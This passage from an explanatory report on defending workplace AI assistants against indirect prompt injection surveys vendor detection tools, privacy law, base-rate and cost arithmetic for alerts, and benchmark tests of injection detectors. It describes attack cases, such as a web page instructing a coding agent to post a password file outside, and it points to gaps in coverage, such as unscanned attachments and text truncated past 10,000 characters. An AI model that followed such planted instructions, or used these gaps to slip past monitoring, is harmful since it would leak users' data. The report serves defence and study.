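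Google documents less for administrators to search. The attributes in Google's *Gemini for Workspace log events* include the user, the time, the application and the type of AI action. None records a detected injection, though Google says the list is incomplete. Adversa AI's *Google Workspace Gemini Agent Security Risks*, an assessment by a security company, also found no documentation of real-time injection detection as a default monitoring feature. *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* (Gavish, 2026) describes how Google continually updates its defences. But as far as the documentation shows, a company's security team might learn of the invoice only if the clerk reported the notice.

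### On the employee's computer

Some employees, especially programmers, run AI agents on their own computers. These agents can open files and run commands with the employee's access rights. Microsoft's Defender for Endpoint, which protects the computers themselves, can inspect agents through hooks. A hook is a point at which the agent passes information to another program and lets it intervene before the agent continues. Microsoft describes checks at three such points:

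- when the user submits a prompt
- before the agent calls a tool
- after the tool returns its output

In Microsoft's example, a coding agent reads a project's documentation online. The page contains hidden instructions to open a type of local settings file that often holds passwords and post its contents to an outside address. Defender can detect the injection in the tool output and block the action before any data leaves the computer. If Defender misses the injection, the next check examines the tool call that would send the data.

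The invoice would reach these checks only if the clerk used a supported agent on her computer to fetch her email. Copilot's summaries come from Microsoft's servers, so the checks do not cover them.

Administrators can run these checks in block mode or audit mode. When Defender blocks an action, it notifies the user in the agent's window and through Windows, and sends the security team an alert rated from low to critical. In audit mode, it marks the alert as informational. Microsoft recommends starting in audit mode on a few computers, reviewing the alerts for one to two weeks, and reporting any false positives. It then recommends extending audit mode to more computers and switching to block mode once the alerts prove accurate.

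The reason for this advice is that a false alarm does more harm in block mode, where it interrupts somebody's work, possibly in the middle of a long task, than in audit mode, where it takes up a few minutes of an analyst's time. Audit mode also lets the company see what the detector would have blocked in its own traffic, which may look very different from the supplier's test data. For instance, a software company whose programmers write about prompt injection might get many more false alarms than an accounting firm.

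A trial in audit mode shows which harmless actions the detector would stop, but not which injections it misses, because those produce no alert. A real attack during the trial would also go ahead with only an informational alert, which analysts may not read until later.

Microsoft has announced that this protection is generally available on Windows, although some of its setup instructions still describe a preview that requires beta updates. jeffreyappel.nl's *Configure AI agent runtime protection preview with Microsoft Defender for Endpoint* lists Anthropic's Claude Code and several versions of GitHub Copilot among the agents that Defender can inspect through hooks. For some agents without hooks, Defender can instead examine the traffic between the agent and the language model. This does not work if the agent accepts only one specific security certificate (certificate pinning) or uses the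 newer web protocol HTTP/3.

Microsoft offers similar checks on prompts, tool calls and tool responses for agents that run elsewhere but are managed through its Agent 365 service. Its competitor Proofpoint sells monitoring through software on computers, browser extensions and the connections between agents and their tools. Help Net Security's *Proofpoint addresses AI threats with intent-based security* reports that the product compares an AI's behaviour with the original request, so it appears to be a behavioural check. The description comes from Proofpoint and includes no error rates.

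### On the network

A company can also check what its employees send to outside AI services. Microsoft Entra Internet Access routes employees' web traffic through Microsoft's cloud, where administrators can set rules for it. Its prompt injection protection is generally available. Microsoft says this feature checks the traffic with Azure AI Prompt Shields, the detector it sells to software developers.

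Most web traffic is encrypted, so the service must decrypt it to read a prompt. It does this by presenting its own security certificate to the employee's computer in place of the AI tool's. Administrators can supply that certificate or let Microsoft manage it, according to *Protect enterprise generative AI apps with prompt injection protection* (2026). They also specify where the prompt appears in each request, though the service has built-in settings for ChatGPT, Claude and several other AI tools.

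If the clerk pasted the invoice into ChatGPT, the gateway could scan the text on its way out. In its preview documentation Microsoft listed several limits:

- The service scans text but not uploaded files, so it would not check the invoice if she attached it as a PDF.
- It handles prompts of up to 10,000 characters, about three pages, and truncates longer ones.
- It does not support applications that format their requests differently, such as Gemini.
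- If requests arrive faster than a set rate, it blocks the excess.

The documentation does not specify whether the service truncates the prompt itself or only the copy it scans. If it truncates only the copy, an injection placed late in a long document would reach the model unscanned.

The gateway's most important limit for indirect injection is that it inspects what employees send to an AI service, not the web pages that the AI reads. When a chatbot looks up a page to answer a question, the page usually travels from the website to the chatbot supplier's servers without crossing the company's network. The gateway can therefore catch a direct injection that an employee types or an indirect one that the employee unknowingly pastes in, but not an injection on a page that the chatbot fetched.

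Employees can also see Prompt Shield's false alarms. Microsoft's *Configure Prompt Shield for AI Traffic Inspection* warns that the service may block prompts that match injection patterns, and that employees need to know how to report mistakes. The document presents the gateway as a safeguard for AI applications whose own protections are weak or absent.

The closest comparable product, from the security company CrowdStrike, runs on the employee's computer instead of at a gateway. CrowdStrike's *Network Inspection* describes how the software intercepts traffic to supported AI applications and monitors both prompts and responses. The software reports what it finds but cannot block anything, and it does not process attachments or events larger than one mebibyte, roughly a million characters.

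### In workplace chat

For chat, the documented checks cover the AI features, not conversations between colleagues. Slack's *Securing the Agentic Enterprise* (2025) describes filters that analyse what users type into its assistant, Slackbot, and its AI search. The filters look for prompt injection and other risks, such as hate speech and self-harm. Slack says it may modify or block requests and answers that fail its checks, and that during an investigation administrators can find out what each user asked its AI.

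These filters check the person asking the question. In an indirect attack, the question is innocent and the injection is in an older message that the AI retrieves to answer it. Slack's listed measures against this problem include "context engineering", meant to reduce the risk of prompt injection, and filtering of web addresses, which could make it harder to smuggle data out through a link. Slack gives no details of its context engineering and does not describe a way to alert a security team to an injection in a message. Slack's engineers describe its general audit logs as covering actions such as logging in, updating a profile and downloading a file.

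Microsoft Teams can move a harmful message after delivery to a quarantine that administrators manage, though Microsoft does not mention prompt injection when describing this feature. Copilot's audit records can identify individual Teams messages that Copilot read, so a security team could at least trace which employees' requests had drawn on a suspicious message. In explaining Gemini's checks, Google refers to emails and documents but gives no example involving Google Chat messages.

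### Channels without documented coverage

A company that bought every product described above would still have gaps. Collab365's *Defender blocks hostile email prompts before Copilot sees them* warns against assuming that the new email filter makes files, Teams messages or web pages safe for an assistant to use. Suppliers may run checks that they have not published, but their documentation describes none for the following:

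| Channel | No documented check for |
|---|---|
| Inbound email | Injections in attachments, at the mail gateway |
| Shared files | Injections in a stored file before an assistant opens it |
| Web pages | Injections in a page, at the company's gateway, before a cloud assistant reads it |
| Chat messages | Injections in ordinary messages in Slack, Teams or Google Chat when someone sends them |
| Tool outputs | Agents outside the suppliers' lists of supported products |

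Chat has the widest of these gaps because no supplier describes scanning a message when a guest or a hijacked account posts it. If an assistant retrieves the message later, Copilot's XPIADetected field could record an injection in a Teams message, but Slack and Google document no comparable record. The gap is smaller for files because Copilot and Gemini both run a classifier on a file when they use it, before its content reaches the model, even if an injection has been stored there unnoticed for months.

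### Who can read the records

The records differ greatly in how much they reveal about employees. Copilot's audit log contains metadata about each interaction but not the text of prompts or answers. Splunk's *Getting Started With Copilot Log Analysis for Security in Microsoft 365* says that Microsoft limited the log this way deliberately. An analyst can see that the clerk used Copilot at 8:40 and that it read a particular email, but not what she asked. Microsoft's *Audit log activities* says that the text of prompts is available in two other places, a search tool for company content and a data-security tool that displays AI interactions.

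This separation lets a company give more people access to the log than to the conversations. Analysts can start with the metadata and ask for the text only when a detection or a complaint justifies it. The separation also slows analysts down, because someone has to read the invoice to decide whether XPIADetected was right about it.

Google requires administrators to have one privilege to search Gemini's log and another to use the more powerful investigation tool, which is available only in some editions. A company can switch off administrators' ability to view content, require a second person to review bulk actions, and make investigators give a reason for their actions.

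### What data-protection law requires

Scanning for injections means reading people's messages, at least by machine, and the law in many countries limits this. The UK regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO, 2023), said in its October guidance on monitoring workers that data protection law allows monitoring if it is necessary and proportionate and respects workers' rights. The guidance is under review because Parliament has since changed the law.

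Under the ICO's *Specific data protection considerations for different ways or methods of monitoring workers*, an employer must complete a data protection impact assessment before monitoring emails or chat. This is a written analysis of the risks to the people affected and how to reduce them. The employer must also tell workers the purpose of the monitoring, and must not open the content of messages unless it has a clear policy explaining when it may do so. The ICO also asks employers to consider excluding some communications, such as emails to trade union representatives.

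An employer that buys a product keeps these duties. In most cases the employer is the "controller", which decides why and how to use the data, and the supplier handles the data on its behalf. The employer needs a written contract with the supplier and enough information about the tool to do its own assessment. Vague descriptions such as Slack's "context engineering" could make that assessment harder.

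The ICO says that an employer would struggle to justify monitoring content if network traffic data would serve the same purpose. Employers have a fairly good reason to check content for prompt injection, because the attack is in the text and a record of who wrote to whom would not show it. That reason justifies automated scanning better than it justifies letting staff read whole conversations. The ICO suggests using traffic data to narrow down which content to check. A team that starts with Copilot's metadata and opens only the flagged email would be doing much the same.

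Decrypting employees' web traffic is harder to justify than scanning incoming mail because it can expose their private browsing and the personal questions they ask a chatbot. The ICO says network monitoring may be high risk, particularly if the employer uses it to draw conclusions about individual workers. Instead of more detailed monitoring, it suggests blocking suspicious traffic or sending the worker to a page where they can ask for a review.

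The ICO advises employers to consider the least invasive means available for dealing with outside threats. Prevention can be less invasive than detection, since the rule that keeps external email out of Copilot does not need to examine what a message says. An employer that also wants to scan messages should be able to explain in its assessment what the scan adds.

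## Why rare attacks make detection hard, and why it still helps

Almost all the messages a company scans are harmless, so even an accurate detector can raise mostly false alerts. Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, worked out how serious this problem is for software that searches computer logs for break-ins.

### How many alerts are real

Axelsson imagined a small office network that logs about 100,000 events a day, two of which are intrusions. Call the base rate p, the detection rate d and the false-positive rate f. Among N events, Np are attacks, and the detector flags Npd of them. The other N(1 − p) events are harmless, and it flags N(1 − p)f of those. Dividing the real alerts by all alerts cancels N and leaves

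share of alerts that are real = pd / (pd + (1 − p)f)

Researchers often call this share the precision. In Axelsson's network, a detector that caught every intrusion and flagged only one harmless event in 100,000 would have a precision of 66%. If it caught 70% of intrusions, precision would fall only to 58%. A false-positive rate of one in 1,000 would lower precision much further, to about 2%, because the detector would raise about 100 false alarms a day and at most two real ones.

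The same formula applies to email. Suppose a company scans one million messages, 8 of which contain injections, using a detector with an 82% detection rate and a 1% false-positive rate. The detector would raise about 6.6 true alerts and 10,000 false ones, so roughly one alert in 1,500 would be real. The table keeps the detection rate at 82% and varies the other assumptions, and all its figures are illustrative.

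| Injected messages per million | False-positive rate | True alerts | False alerts | Share of alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1% | 6.6 | 10,000 | 0.07% |
| 8 | 0.1% | 6.6 | 1,000 | 0.7% |
| 8 | 0.01% | 6.6 | 100 | 6% |
| 1,000 | 1% | 820 | 9,990 | 8% |
| 1,000 | 0.01% | 820 | 100 | 89% |

The 82% is close to the best result in one of Liu's tests of agent detectors. The rate of 8 in a million comes from public web pages and may not apply to email. An attack on a web page reaches an AI only if the AI visits that page, but the sender of an email chooses the target and can send thousands of copies in a day.

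At 8 attacks per million, a perfect detection rate would add only 1.4 true alerts, whereas cutting the false-positive rate to 0.01% would remove 9,900 false ones. This can be hard to see in published tests because they contain so many attacks. Abbasi, Núñez V. and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, examined eleven evaluations and found that attacks or anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the mixed test sets. They calculated that if 2% of an agent's sessions were attacks, one of their own detectors would raise 12.2 false alerts for every true one. The type of harmless traffic mattered as much as the base rate, with precision at 12% when all the harmless sessions were ordinary and 4% when all were easily mistaken for attacks.

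Staff may stop reading alerts long before precision falls that low. Axelsson cited studies of operators in power stations and paper mills and on ships, which suggested that most people stop trusting an alarm that is wrong half the time. He knew of no such experiments in computer security.

Checking fewer messages can improve precision. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026), which applies the same arithmetic to fraud with faked voices and video, suggests limiting checks to high-value decisions, where attacks are a larger share of the traffic. Suppose 20,000 of the million emails concern payments and 4 of the 8 injections are among them. If the detector checked only those emails, it would raise 3.3 true alerts and 200 false ones, a precision of 1.6% instead of 0.07%. The other four injections would go unchecked.

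### When an alert is worth acting on

Low precision does not by itself make a detector useless, because a missed attack may cost far more than a false alarm. Let P be the probability that a particular message contains an injection. Acting on a harmless message costs C_false, and failing to act on an injected one costs C_miss. The expected cost of acting is (1 − P) × C_false, and the expected cost of doing nothing is P × C_miss. Acting is therefore cheaper when P is greater than

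C_false / (C_false + C_miss)

Ling and Sheng (2008) give this derivation in *Cost-Sensitive Learning and the Class Imbalance Problem*, assuming that correct decisions cost nothing. The rule goes back to work such as Elkan's *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (2001). Elkan points out that it can be rational to refuse a large credit card payment that is probably legitimate. The costs can also be non-monetary, such as wasted time.

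The right threshold depends on what happens to a flagged item. In this invented example, a missed injection costs 1,000 euros on average, including injections that the AI ignores.

| Action | Cost of a false alarm | Act when the probability exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| Silent alert | 2 euros of an analyst's time | 0.2% |
| Quarantined email | 20 euros for a delayed invoice | 2% |
| Blocked task | 100 euros of lost work | 9% |

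With a 1% false-positive rate and 8 injections per million, 0.07% of alerts are real. Even a silent alert then costs more than it saves, because analysts would spend about 20,000 euros of time on false alerts to prevent 6,560 euros in losses. With a 0.01% false-positive rate, 6% of alerts are real, which justifies a silent alert or a quarantine but not blocking the task.

A false alarm does more harm when the user cannot get around it. Shire and Kim (2026) note in *PIDS-Bench* that a user can sometimes rephrase a request that a model has refused, whereas an input blocked at a gateway never reaches the model. A false alarm from the first filter in a cascade does little harm, because it only triggers a second check.

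The rule needs a true probability, and a detector's score is usually not one. Most detectors learn from data in which attacks are common. Elkan proved a formula for correcting a probability when the base rate changes but the attacks and the harmless items otherwise stay the same. It is simplest in odds, the probability of an attack divided by the probability of no attack:

new odds = old odds × (odds of an attack in real traffic / odds of an attack in the training data)

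Suppose a detector trained on equal numbers of attacks and harmless messages gives an email a score of 90%, which correctly means odds of 9 to 1 in its training data. If 8 in a million real messages contain injections, the odds for a real email with that score are about 9 × 0.000008, a probability of about 0.007%. A team that read the score as a 90% chance of attack would quarantine the email, although only about one in 14,000 emails with that score would contain an injection.

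Some systems allow low-scoring items, block high-scoring ones and send the rest to a more expensive reviewer. In tests reported in *From Detection to Decision* (Lan, Kaul and colleagues, 2026), detectors had to send more than 91.8% of inputs to an LLM judge before the system missed no more than 1% of attacks. That share would not carry over to ordinary email, because 88% of the test items were attacks. But the result shows that a first detector can save little work if it gives many attacks a low score. Ling and Sheng describe an alternative in which the team tries different thresholds on labelled examples and keeps the one that costs least. The scores must rank items correctly but need not be accurate probabilities. A company that receives 8 injections in a million messages would have few real attacks to test thresholds on.

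Sometimes the best policy is to disregard the detector. In *Evaluation of Intrusion Detection Systems*, Ulvila and Gaffney (2003) calculated when this is true for a detector of computer break-ins, assuming that a missed attack costs 500 times as much as a false alarm. Ignoring every alarm was cheapest if fewer than about one in 15 million attempts to use the system were attacks, and treating every attempt as an attack was cheapest if more than 0.71% were. The rule that keeps all external email out of Copilot similarly treats every external email as an attack. It makes sense where attacks are common, a miss would be very expensive, or staff can easily do without AI summaries of outside mail.

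### False alarms in long tasks

An AI agent may read dozens of items to complete one task, and any of them can set off a false alarm. If the detector wrongly flags each harmless item with probability f, it passes each one with probability 1 − f. If these errors are independent, it passes all n items with probability (1 − f)ⁿ. The chance that it wrongly stops the task is therefore

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

With a 1% false-positive rate, a detector has an 18% chance of wrongly stopping a task of 20 items and a 39% chance of wrongly stopping one of 50. At a 0.01% rate, the chance for 20 items is 0.2%. A detector that seems tolerable for single emails can make an agent unreliable when its tasks involve many items.

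Liu's data allow a rough check of the formula. The harmless tasks on one benchmark averaged 3.5 tool outputs each. One classifier flagged 30.1% of the outputs, so the formula predicts that 71% of tasks would stop, and 69.1% did. Another flagged 31.9%, which gives a prediction of 74%, but only 53.6% of tasks stopped. The formula can overestimate because false alarms cluster. If a detector always flags a certain kind of confirmation message, three such messages in one task stop only that task. Tasks also vary in length, which makes the share stopped lower than it would be if every task had the average number of outputs.

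### An attacker who keeps trying

Microsoft argues for alerts as well as automatic blocking because a determined attacker keeps trying after a failure. If each try succeeds independently with probability s, and nothing stops the attacker, the chance of at least one success in k tries is 1 − (1 − s)ᵏ. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) gives an example where s is 1%, so the chance of at least one success is about 60% after 90 tries and 98% after 400.

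Detection changes this if a failed try can end the campaign. Suppose the company detects each failed try and shuts the attacker out with probability q. One of three things then happens on each try:

- The try succeeds, with probability s.
- It fails and the campaign ends, with probability (1 − s)q.
- It fails unnoticed, with probability (1 − s)(1 − q), and the attacker is back at the start.

If E is the chance of eventual success, then E = s + (1 − s)(1 − q)E, and solving for E gives

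E = s / (s + q − sq)

The table shows the result for two values of s.

| Chance that a failed try ends the campaign (q) | Eventual success if s = 1% | Eventual success if s = 0.5% |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 100% |
| 1% | 50% | 33% |
| 5% | 17% | 9% |
| 20% | 4.8% | 2.5% |
| 50% | 2.0% | 1.0% |

If nobody ever notices a failed try, halving the chance that each try succeeds only doubles the number of tries the attacker needs. If defenders have some chance of noticing each failed try, the same improvement roughly halves the attacker's chance of ever succeeding, unless that chance of noticing is very small. Detection and partial prevention therefore make each other more valuable. If a control makes an attack impossible, the attacker fails however many times they try, with or without a detector.

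The probability q is usually much lower than the detection rate, because someone also has to act on the alert. If a detector flags 82% of failed attempts and the security team blocks the sender after a quarter of those alerts, q is about 20%. If the team has stopped checking alerts because of a queue of 10,000 false ones, q is close to zero, however well the detector scores in tests.

Attackers can also be easier to identify if they keep sending injections. Suppose 8 senders in a million are attackers, they put an injection in every message, and the detector has the 82% and 1% rates used above. After one alert, the chance that the sender is an attacker is 0.07%. It rises to 5% if the sender's first two messages both set off alerts, and to 82% if the first three do. These figures assume that false alarms are independent, but they often are not. A harmless newsletter with an odd footer, for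 example, would set off an alert every time. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* studies how long a team should wait for more evidence before acting on an alarm. In its simulations, a simple rule for choosing the waiting time did better than common alternatives such as acting after a fixed number of alarms.

### Where the persistent-attacker model fails

The probability model assumes that every attempt has the same chance of success. That was nearly true of a small open language model in *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (2026). About half of single attempts with the most effective type of attack worked, and resending the same prompt ten times produced at least one success 93.6% of the time, slightly less often than independent attempts would.

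The assumption that attempts are independent fits stronger models less well. Schneier on Security quotes a single-attempt success rate of 3.1% for GPT 5.6 Sol, which would imply 38% success within 15 independent attempts, but the measured figure was 20.0%. For an older model, The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports 4.7% success on one attempt and 63% within 100, where independence would predict 99%. Some attacks probably fail on certain tasks however often they are repeated, while others succeed quickly. Assuming independence therefore overstates what an attacker gains from repetition alone.

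An attacker who learns from each failure can do better than this. *LLMail-Inject* (2025), the paper on Microsoft's email attack challenge, reports that successful teams made an average of 89 submissions before their first success against a text classifier and 506 against an LLM judge, though the counts varied very widely between teams. The teams faced almost no penalty for failed submissions. If each failure had carried a 5% risk of ending the campaign, a team would have had about a 1% chance of lasting through 89 of them.

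Shutting out an attacker is also less permanent than in the model. Microsoft gives disabling the user as an example of a response. That works against an employee or a hijacked account, but an outsider who sends email can open a new account. With s at 1% and q at 20%, each identity has a 4.8% chance of success, so an attacker has a 39% chance with ten identities and a 91% chance with fifty. Detection still makes the attacker do more work, since each identity lasts only about five tries. It helps more if the team blocks something the attacker cannot easily replace, such as the hiding technique or the outside server that would receive stolen data.

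An attacker may need only one attempt. Kale and Vishwanath note that the EchoLeak attack on Copilot took a single crafted email. If an injection works half the time, the attacker has at least a 50% chance of eventually succeeding, even if the company detects every failed attempt. Attackers can also practise on their own copy of the same assistant, where the company's detector records nothing, and send the email only after it works there.

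A long run of failed attacks does not prove that an assistant is safe. After an AI assistant withstood 6,000 attempts, Willison (2026) saw no guarantee that a more sophisticated attacker would also fail. He advised against using such systems in production where an injection could do irreversible damage.

### When the detector and the model fail together

An injection does undetected harm only if it gets past the detector and also fools the AI. Suppose an attacker sends 1,000 injections, the AI follows 40% of them and the detector misses 18%. If these failures are independent, their probabilities multiply, and about 72 injections would succeed undetected. But if the injections that the detector misses are also the ones that fool the AI, as many as 180 could succeed.

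*Confidently Wrong* (2026) compared the attacks that two widely used detectors missed with those they caught. The missed attacks succeeded against the target models 39% to 44% of the time, and the caught ones 37% to 46%. The detectors were therefore about as likely to catch an attack that would have failed as one that would have worked.

These were existing attacks, though, not written to beat both defences. A model trained to refuse known attacks and a detector trained to flag them may both miss an attack with unfamiliar wording, such as the invoice's hidden line, which has no override phrase. Controls that don't depend on the wording, such as requiring a second person to approve payments, are less likely to fail on the same message.

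The same caution applies to a second detector. Ulvila and Gaffney show how to combine two detectors whose errors are independent. With two that each have an 82% detection rate and a 1% false-positive rate, a team has these choices:

| Act when | Detection rate | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Both flag the message | 67% | 0.01% |
| Either flags the message | 97% | 2% |

Requiring both detectors to flag an item is better when attacks are very rare, and acting when either one flags it is better when attacks are more common or more damaging. If the two detectors make exactly the same errors, both rows return to 82% and 1%, and the company gains nothing by paying for the second. Two classifiers trained on the same public attacks are likely to share more errors than a text classifier and a check on the agent's actions.

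### Acting before the harm is done

An alert limits the harm from an injection only if someone acts in time:

time to detect + time to respond < time until the harm is done

In their calculations, Ulvila and Gaffney assume that detection comes before any damage and that the response is immediate and effective. Abbasi and colleagues' detectors, by contrast, examine an agent's session after it has finished, so they count hijacked sessions that staff identify later rather than actions that were prevented.

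The time a team has to respond depends on the attack. In the invoice example, the harm comes when the clerk pays, which may be an hour or a day after she reads the summary, so an analyst who responds within thirty minutes could warn her. An injection that makes an assistant send data to an outside server can finish in seconds, before anyone has opened the alert. Sending many copies at once also leaves little time to respond. If an attacker emails 200 employees at once and each copy has a 1% chance of success, there is an 87% chance that at least one works, and blocking the sender afterwards does not affect those 200 emails.

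Slow responses also raise the probability at which an alert is worth acting on. In the silent-alert example, a missed injection cost 1,000 euros, and the team acted on any probability above 0.2%. If staff respond in time to only one alert in ten, acting on an alert for a real injection saves 100 euros on average, and the threshold rises to 2%. Waiting for a second or third alert from the same sender strengthens the evidence but leaves less time to respond.

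Block mode removes the delay of waiting for a person to act, but it makes false alarms more disruptive. When harm would be immediate and irreversible, the company needs either an automatic block or a control that works without recognising the attack. A late alert can still limit further damage, since staff can remove unopened copies of the email and replace a leaked password.

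## Laboratory tests of detectors

Suppliers publish few error rates for their detectors, so most of the evidence comes from researchers who test them on benchmarks. These are fixed collections of known attacks and harmless text. The results depend heavily on the benchmark. At the same false-positive rate, one detector caught 95.1% of the injections in one benchmark and 2.1% in another.

Lowering a detector's threshold raises both its detection rate and its false-positive rate. Many researchers therefore set the threshold so that the detector flags 1% of harmless items, and report how many attacks it catches at that setting. Others report the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless item. A perfect detector has an AUROC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5. A detector with a fairly high AUROC can still perform poorly at low false-positive rates.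 On one benchmark in Liu's tests, the open detector ProtectAI v2 had an AUROC of 0.82 but caught only 0.5% of the injections at a 1% false-positive rate.

### Replaying an agent's work

Liu compared fifteen downloadable detectors and two LLM judges on three benchmarks. AgentDojo simulates an office workspace, a bank, a travel site and a Slack workspace, with places in their data where a tester can plant attacks. τ-bench simulates customer service at a retailer and an airline. BIPIA supplies emails, tables and programming answers, and instructions for testers to plant in them.

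To count a detector's errors, a researcher has to know which items contain an injection. AgentDojo comes with the sequence of tool calls that solves each of its 97 tasks. Liu ran those calls without a language model, in a copy of the environment that contained no attacks, and saved the 339 outputs, so all of them are known to be harmless.

Liu then put attack text in every available place and ran the same calls again. The outputs that differed from their clean counterparts were the ones that contained injected text, since the calls were fixed and nothing else could cause a difference. For example, a calendar lookup might return the same events plus a new sentence in one description, while a bank balance lookup returns the same figure as before.

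Liu at first searched each output for the exact attack text, but AgentDojo changes the line breaks when it formats an output. The search therefore wrongly labelled every output that contained one of the attacks as harmless. A detector that correctly flagged those outputs would have appeared to raise false alarms.

τ-bench has no built-in attacks, so Liu took instructions from another benchmark, InjecAgent, and added them to product names, which an outside seller might control in a real marketplace. This gave 584 injected outputs to set against 1,533 harmless ones. For BIPIA, Liu planted the benchmark's own instructions in its emails, tables and answers, which made 2,435 injected items alongside 1,200 harmless ones.

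### Results that did not carry over

The table shows eight of the detectors and both judges. The two false-alarm columns use each detector's default threshold, and the detection rates use a threshold that flags 1% of the harmless items in the same benchmark.

| Detector | Harmless AgentDojo outputs flagged | AgentDojo tasks stopped | Detection, AgentDojo | Detection, τ-bench | Detection, BIPIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
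| Horizon-Labs | 0.0% | 0.0% | 82.2% | 100.0% | 37.7% |
| Wolf Defender | 0.9% | 3.1% | 73.8% | 90.8% | 3.5% |
| Prismor | 6.5% | 17.5% | 72.2% | 15.2% | 4.0% |
| Prompt Guard 2, larger | 0.6% | 2.1% | 69.4% | 57.9% | 10.4% |
| Prompt Guard 2, smaller | 0.0% | 0.0% | 60.9% | 60.8% | 31.7% |
| Sheltron | 10.6% | 28.9% | 20.1% | 95.2% | 57.2% |
| PIGuard | 29.5% | 59.8% | 2.1% | 52.7% | 95.1% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 30.1% | 69.1% | 0.5% | 10.1% | 0.7% |
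| Judge (Qwen2.5-7B) | – | – | 57.4% | 54.3% | 14.9% |
| Judge (Llama-3.1-8B) | – | – | 55.3% | 78.3% | 8.3% |

PIGuard was the best detector on BIPIA and one of the worst on AgentDojo. At its default threshold, it caught 73.1% of AgentDojo's injections but also flagged 20.0% of the harmless outputs. One of its false alarms was a bank's message that read "Password updated.", which it gave the highest possible score. Raising the threshold to cut false alarms to 1% also removed almost all of the correct detections.

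False alarms were more predictable from one benchmark to another than detection was. Liu ranked the detectors on each benchmark and measured how well the rankings agreed, on a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. Between the two agent benchmarks, the agreement was 0.67 for false alarms and 0.28 for detection. Between BIPIA and AgentDojo, the agreement for detection was 0.01. None of the agreements on detection was statistically significant, but with only fifteen detectors, the test could have missed a weak relationship.

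False alarms on ordinary text did not predict false alarms on tool outputs. ProtectAI v2 flagged 1.2% of business emails and 0.5% of web pages, but it flagged 66.9% of harmless tool outputs in τ-bench and 30.1% in AgentDojo, where the false alarms were enough to stop 69.1% of the tasks.

Detection rates also varied with the kind of injection. Some BIPIA instructions tell the assistant to do an unrelated, harmless task, such as answering a different question. PIGuard caught 93% of these and Prompt Guard 1 caught 39%, while no other method caught more than 20%. Sheltron caught 87% of the BIPIA instructions that instead change how the assistant carries out the user's own task, like the hidden line in the supplier's invoice.

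These figures slightly overstate the detectors' performance, because Liu set each 1% threshold on the same harmless items used for the test. A company would have to choose a threshold before seeing its traffic. The main AgentDojo test also used only three attack templates, so its 432 injected outputs amount to far fewer than 432 independent attacks. In a second test with five other templates, Horizon-Labs caught 87.9% and PIGuard 7.9%, which suggests that the choice of templates does not explain the gap between them.

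### The form of the training data

Liu's explanation is that detectors work on inputs that have the same form as their training examples. Liu found 1,116 complete BIPIA items in PIGuard's published training data, including whole emails with and without planted attacks. None of the attack strings in Liu's main BIPIA test were among these items, but the strings came from the same benchmark and Liu inserted them into the same kinds of email and table, so the test was close to PIGuard's training. Liu cites an earlier evaluation of nine open detectors, which used BIPIA's email and table tasks and concluded that PIGuard was effective against indirect injection.

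PIGuard's training data also contained 53 of the 62 InjecAgent attacks, but as short prompts instead of text inside tool outputs. Training on these attacks did not help PIGuard detect them when Liu placed them in τ-bench product names. It caught 52.1% of the outputs with an attack from its training data and 55.8% of those with one of the other attacks.

Horizon-Labs shows the opposite pattern. Its developers trained it on attacks planted in documents and tool responses, and it led on both agent benchmarks even though Liu found none of the three benchmarks' attacks in the five most relevant training datasets. The evidence is limited because only these two developers published enough data to check, and Liu's search could find only exact copies. Liu also did not retrain a detector on the same attacks in a different form, which would have tested the explanation more directly.

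Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, found a similar problem in probes that read a model's activations. Fomin combined 18 public datasets with about 105,000 items. In the usual test, a probe is trained on part of every dataset and tested on the rest. In the stricter test, it is trained on all the datasets except one and tested on that one. From the usual test to the stricter one, the AUROC fell from 0.996 to 0.912 for one language model, and by 8.0 to 16.5 percentage points across four models.

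In Fomin's usual test, a probe wrongly flagged 0.8% of harmless emails from the archive of the energy company Enron, but a probe that had not trained on Enron emails flagged 17.4%. Some of the datasets contained only attacks and others only harmless text, so a probe could get the right answer by recognising which dataset an item came from. A separate classifier could identify the dataset up to 96.6% of the time.

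Detectors perform worse on new attacks, as they do on new datasets. Hashmi and colleagues trained detectors on the first phase of Microsoft's LLMail-Inject email challenge and tested them on the second. They measured F1, which combines precision and the detection rate into a score from 0 to 1. For predicting whether an email would make the assistant call a tool, F1 was 0.527 when they mixed the phases at random and 0.077 when they tested on the second phase. For predicting whether an attack would succeed completely, F1 fell from 0.167 to zero. Choosing the best possible threshold for the second phase raised this last score only to 0.024, so a poorly placed threshold was not the main cause.

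F1 dropped less when the task was to predict, after the assistant had called a tool, whether the call contained the attacker's address. It was 0.969 on the random split and 0.939 on the later phase. Hashmi and colleagues infer that checking tool calls may be more reliable than judging emails early. However, the AUROC on the later phase was only 0.625, so the high F1 is probably due largely to how often those calls contained the attacker's address.

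### A probe test that needs no model

Kale and Vishwanath ran six open language models as agents in AgentDojo, about 23,000 times each. On the standard test, standard probes reached an AUROC of 0.97 to 1.00, while their classifier, which uses only seven numbers describing position and length, reached 0.91 to 0.98. A high score on that test therefore does not show that a probe detected the injection.

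A fairer test compares each attack with its "clean twin", the same moment in the same task without the injection. In this test, the seven-number classifier's AUROC fell to between 0.65 and 0.75. The standard probes did better, with a median AUROC of 0.87, so they had learned something about injections. But at the default threshold they flagged most of the harmless cases. The table gives the median over the six models for applications the probes had trained on.

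| Harmless case | Flagged by the standard probe | Flagged after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Clean twin | 80% | 17% |
| Harmless notice in the attack's formatting | 98% | 11% |
| Harmless instruction to a person, such as a request to bring a laptop | 90% | 33% |

Kale and Vishwanath retrained the probe with clean twins and harmless notices added to the training data, and they also changed its classifier. The new classifier alone reduced false alarms on clean twins only to 59%, so the new data caused most of the improvement. A comparison in which only the data changed thus supports the idea that training examples largely determine what a detector responds to.

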